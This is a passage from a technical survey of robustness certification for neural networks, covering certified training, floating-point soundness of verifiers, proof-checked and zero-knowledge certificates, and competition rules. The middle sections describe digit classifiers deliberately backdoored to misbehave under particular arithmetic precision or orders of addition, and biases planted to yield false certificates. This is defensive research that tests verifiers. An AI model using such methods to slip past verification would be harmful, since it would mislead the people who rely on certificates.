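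AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.48 points at the smaller radius and 0.32 at the larger, but with 10,000 test images, each certified accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. Tuning has a larger effect. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings and certified it with alpha-beta-CROWN, it reached 59.80% at 2/255, almost five points below the published figure. At 8/255, well-tuned IBP is within 0.6 points of AD-CERT in certified accuracy, and the newer methods mainly improve standard accuracy.

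Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods by a single configuration each, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs and found settings for SABR and MTL-IBP at radius 2/255 that beat previously published results. SABR generally did better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. They conclude that recent progress is smaller than reported, especially at larger radii.

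### Networks built for interval bounds

Training can also start from an architecture in which few signs cancel. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, write a network as the difference $\Phi_+ - \Phi_-$ of two subnetworks with non-negative weights and nondecreasing activation functions. Neither subnetwork's output can fall when an input rises. On a box with lowest corner $\underline{x}$ and highest corner $\overline{x}$, the output therefore lies in

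$$\big[\Phi_+(\underline{x}) - \Phi_-(\overline{x}),\;\; \Phi_+(\overline{x}) - \Phi_-(\underline{x})\big].$$

Evaluating each subnetwork at both corners is enough to compute this interval. IBP returns the same interval because it is exact within each subnetwork and loses tightness only in the final subtraction.

How loose interval bounds are depends on how the function is split into terms. For example, $1 - |x - 1|$ ranges over $[0, 1]$ on $[0, 2]$. Bounding each term separately gives $[-2, 2]$ if the function is written as $x - 2\max(x-1, 0)$, but $[-1, 1]$ if it is written as $\min(x, 1) - \max(x - 1, 0)$. No split gives a narrower interval, since the interval must be at least as wide as the function's total rise and fall, here $1 + 1$. Training can find a good split by penalising the interval's width.

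Fingerhut and colleagues measure tightness as the width of the certified output interval divided by the width of the range found by sampling inputs. A ratio of 1 is exact, and sampling can only make the ratio too high. They compared methods on networks trained, without the width penalty, to approximate $\sin x + 0.3 \sin 3x + 0.05x$ for $x$ between $-3$ and 3, with $\epsilon = 0.05$:

| Layers | IBP and the paper's own interval | CROWN | alpha-CROWN |
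|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Alpha-CROWN's average ratio is at most 1.004 at every depth, but this is an easy setting. The target function has one input and six turning points, so only about one in ten of these short intervals contains a turning point. On the rest, the function only rises or only falls. With eight layers, alpha-CROWN took 20,600 times as long as evaluating the two corners. The experiments cover only regression, so they don't show whether classifiers of this form could match the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

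## Rounding errors and checkable certificates

The proof that CROWN's result is a lower bound assumes exact real arithmetic. Most programs instead use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in the 32-bit format, 53 in the 64-bit format), and round every result to fit. Rounding in the verifier can make the bound wrong even for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. If the bound is correct for that network, it may still not hold for the deployed network, which rounds when it computes the logits.

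### Rounding in the verifier

On the example network, CROWN bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ on $[-2, 3]$ from above by the chord $0.6y_1 + 1.2$, which meets the ReLU at $y_1 = 3$. Neither 0.6 nor 1.2 has a finite binary expansion, so both must be rounded. In the 32-bit format both round up, and the stored line stays on or above the ReLU. In the more precise 64-bit format both round down, and the stored line is not a valid upper bound because it passes about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ below the ReLU at $y_1 = 3$.

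Such errors add up in long sums. Each rounding changes a value by a relative error of at most $u$, which is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers, and each product in a sum of $n$ products goes through at most $n$ roundings. Without overflow or underflow, the total error is therefore at most about

$$n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

whatever the order of the additions. For the 784 pixels of a digit, $nu$ is about $0.00005$. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the error could reach 0.005, even when the sum itself is close to zero. Typical errors are much smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

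### The order of operations

In the deployed network, the result also depends on the order in which the program adds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate this with $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which gives 0 in 64-bit arithmetic from left to right but 1 if the large numbers cancel first. They use a smaller sum, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, to show the effect of precision, but in 32-bit arithmetic it depends on the order too. Between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$, the 32-bit format contains only even integers, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$ and the 1 disappears. Suppose that a margin equals this sum minus 0.5:

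| Arithmetic | Sum | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.5 |
| 64-bit, either order | 1 | 0.5 |
| 32-bit, large numbers cancelled first | 1 | 0.5 |
| 32-bit, left to right | 0 | $-0.5$ |

A verifier can correctly prove that the margin is 0.5 in exact arithmetic while the deployed network, because of rounding, chooses the rival class. Ordinary weights rarely cancel drastically enough to cause an error this large, but smaller errors do occur. A certified bound of $0.000001$ doesn't guarantee the deployed model's prediction if rounding can change its margin by more than that.

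The order of arithmetic operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, and on parallel processors it may change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretically sound verifier, which covers the exact output of the real-number network, from a practically sound one, which covers every output that the deployed network can produce.

### Tests with networks that react to arithmetic

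To test verifiers for practical soundness, Szász and colleagues took a classifier for handwritten digits and added backdoors triggered by how the arithmetic is carried out rather than by the image. Precision triggers the backdoor in two of the resulting networks, and the order of addition triggers it in three. The networks classify 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% when the backdoor is active.

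The three order-dependent networks ran in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, CPUs or GPUs, and batches of 1 or 10 images. The first misbehaved in five environments, the second in one and the third in none. The verifiers then analysed 100 images. In the table, "found" means that the verifier certified none of them, and "missed" means that it certified at least one:

| Verifier | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | 2021 attack on solvers |
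|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-CROWN, 64-bit | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| beta-CROWN, 32-bit | missed | found | missed | missed | not tested |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| DeepPoly | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| DeepZ | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed | missed |
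| RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed | solver error |
| MIPVerify | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |

The last column uses an earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors inside the verifier. It succeeded only against methods that depend on an optimiser's answer, such as MIPVerify, which uses a mixed-integer solver. Beta-CROWN also uses an optimiser, but a poor search only loosens its bound.

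The CROWN-type failures on orders 2 and 3 have a different cause. The backdoor sums constants, so it has no ReLU to relax. CROWN therefore reduces to interval arithmetic in whatever order the verifier's program uses. The resulting bound can be correct for the real-number network and still exclude a value that another order produces. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on order 2 to wider intervals or a fortunate order of operations, and prove that neither interval arithmetic nor DeepZ's variant of it covers every order in general.

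The 32-bit beta-CROWN result on precision is worse because it is a failure of theoretical soundness. The test network violates the certified property in 64-bit arithmetic and would also violate it in exact arithmetic, so the certificates were false even for the real-number network.

No tested environment activated the order-3 backdoor, so those misses concern possible deployments that nobody observed. A change of number format is enough to activate the precision backdoor. But all of these networks were deliberately constructed, and the results do not show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks.

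### Directed rounding

One remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If a verifier does this throughout, its interval always contains the exact result. For the sum above, calculated from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, the steps are

$$2^{24} + 1 \in [2^{24},\, 2^{24} + 2], \qquad 2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} \in [0, 2],$$

and the margin lies in $[-0.5, 1.5]$. This interval includes the deployed network's $-0.5$, so the verifier issues no certificate. If the verifier instead cancels the large numbers first, it obtains exactly 0.5 and certifies a network that fails when it adds from left to right.

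Bounds computed with directed rounding therefore hold for the deployed network only if the verifier also follows that network's precision, rounding rule and order of operations. This is feasible when the deployment always performs the same operations in the same order. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers in decreasing order, by value or by absolute value, does not always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard in general.

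The wider intervals also reduce the number of inputs that can be certified. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, it certified almost no inputs on four of five image classifiers. A modified version that undercounted rounding errors still lost most of its real-arithmetic certificates on three of the classifiers.

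### An allowance for the deployed network's errors

A verifier can also keep the real-number bound and subtract an allowance for rounding. Suppose the real margin is at least $c$ throughout the ball and every computed logit stays within $\delta$ of its real value. The margin between the computed logits is then at least $c - 2\delta$, so the prediction is safe if $c > 2\delta$. The error formula for sums holds for every order of addition, so a verifier can use it to compute an allowance without knowing the order, but the allowance must be large enough for the worst one. For the sum above, it would be about 6, far more than the margin of 0.5.

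Murray developed this approach for certificates based on Lipschitz constants. The floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Murray's method therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and separately bounds the rounding error at every input in the ball. It first checks that no value can overflow, because the error model assumes no overflow.

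Murray also measured how much rounding matters without such an allowance by testing a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions. On three ordinary 32-bit networks, a search found false certificates only at $\ell_2$ radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, it found no counterexample for any certified test image.

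Adding large biases that cancel in real arithmetic changed this. The modified digit network's test accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, the search found another image within radius 0.3 that the deployed network classified differently. On similarly modified networks, the search refuted 2.5% of the certificates for clothing images and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The biases did not change the Lipschitz constants, so the real-number check could not detect them.

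With Murray's allowance for rounding, the certifier rejected every refuted certificate. The allowance reduced certified accuracy only slightly on the ordinary networks, except the one for CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's errors in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of the loss. The check takes milliseconds per image. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof. The theory also covers only activation functions that introduce no rounding of their own, which include the ReLU but not tanh or the sigmoid.

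In principle, CROWN could use the same kind of allowance, because the deployed network's rounding error does not depend on how the verifier obtained $c$. The verifier would still have to account for its own rounding errors in calculating $c$.

### TorchLean: which parts have a proof

Someone who receives a certificate may not want to trust the program that produced it. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a library for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The library represents a network as a computation graph with an exact mathematical meaning, and its theorems about bounds refer to that graph.

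Its guarantees cover less than a complete CROWN verifier:

| Component | Status in TorchLean |
|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Proved sound for supported operations |
| Linear relaxations | Proved for a selected subset of operations |
| Forward and backward CROWN passes | Implemented, but not labelled as proved sound as a whole |
| Certificates from alpha-CROWN or beta-CROWN | A Lean program recomputes and checks the submitted bounds |
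| The external optimiser and branch-and-bound search | No proof and no need to trust them if the check succeeds |
| Agreement with the actual hardware | Assumed |

An external verifier can search for good slopes and multipliers and submit them to a checker with its intermediate bounds. The checker repeats each step but not the search. The paper distinguishes this kind of check, which an executable program performs, from a theorem that Lean's kernel has verified.

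On 30 digit-classification problems from the verification competition, TorchLean's own IBP certified none and its CROWN certified six, in 22.6 seconds. An external alpha-CROWN run certified 13, but these results are trusted only after the Lean checker replays them. The paper calls TorchLean's own results "Lean-verified", but the replay used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose operations run outside the core and have no definition that the core can use.

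TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, with proofs that its interval operations enclose the exact results. This closes part of the gap, but the model is very slow. One stage of training a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with the model, roughly 80,000 times the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python. George and colleagues leave open whether a particular processor matches the model.

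### Certificates that keep the weights secret

Rechecking a CROWN bound normally requires the network's weights, which a company or hospital may not want to disclose. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proposes PANDA, a system for proving CROWN bounds in zero knowledge, which means proving they are correct without revealing the private data used to compute them.

The model's owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then runs CROWN on integers that approximate the real values and proves that each matrix product, sign split and bounding line is correct. The proof doesn't cover the search for the bounding lines, because only the resulting lines need checking.

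For tanh or the sigmoid, the gap between a line and the function is smallest either at an end of the interval or at a point where their slopes are equal. The slopes are equal at no more than two points, so four comparisons are enough to check the line on the whole interval. For an unstable ReLU, the check is that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the interval and that the lower line passes through the origin with a permitted slope.

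The table shows average times on one processor core for $\ell_\infty$ certificates. Drift is the difference between PANDA's output bounds and those of ordinary CROWN:

| Digit network (layers × neurons per hidden layer) | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20, ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.02% |
| 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.03% |
| 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | $-0.01\%$ |
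| 4 × 1,024, sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 2.48% |
| 4 × 1,024, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 6.33% |

The four-layer networks have about 2.9 million parameters. CROWN takes 0.44 seconds on the ReLU version, so even checking the proof takes about 22 times as long as computing the bound with access to the weights. A network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, which used 8-bit instead of 14-bit integers, had a drift of $-12.6\%$.

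Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA certified every case that CROWN had certified. But they tested only those cases, so the experiment could reveal lost certificates but not false ones. False certificates are the greater concern because PANDA rounds down whenever it rescales a number, which is unsafe for an upper bound. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the soundness of the integer calculation, even for the integer version of the network. They report that Azkaban, a concurrent system based on DeepZ, does guarantee soundness under such rounding, but with slower proving and larger proofs.

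The cryptographic proof therefore shows that the owner carried out the stated integer calculation, which is weaker than proving robustness. The tested program also does not yet keep the weights secret, because it omits the zero-knowledge versions of its components. Zhong and colleagues expect adding them to increase proving time by a small constant factor.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding also complicates counterexamples, since an input may violate a property in one program and satisfy it in another. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance changes the problem. On the example network, the smallest margin over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ is $4.75 - 4\epsilon$ if inputs may lie outside $[-1, 1]$. At $\epsilon = 1.18745$ this margin is $0.0002$, so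 the network is safe, but an input tolerance of $0.0001$ would admit an input with a margin of $-0.0002$.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the outputs it computes:

| Submitted counterexample | Points | Can it refute another tool's "safe" verdict? |
|---|---|---|
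| Valid input, outputs violate the property exactly | 10 | yes |
| Valid input, outputs violate it only within a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 | no |

Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn full points. At $\epsilon = 1.18748$, the example network's smallest margin is $0.00008$. A proof of safety would be correct because this margin is positive, but the input with that margin would also count as a counterexample within the tolerance.

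The fixed program makes the classification reproducible, but its outputs are also rounded. If the real margin is slightly positive and the computed one slightly negative, the counterexample counts as exact, and a verifier that correctly proved the real-number network safe loses 150 points.
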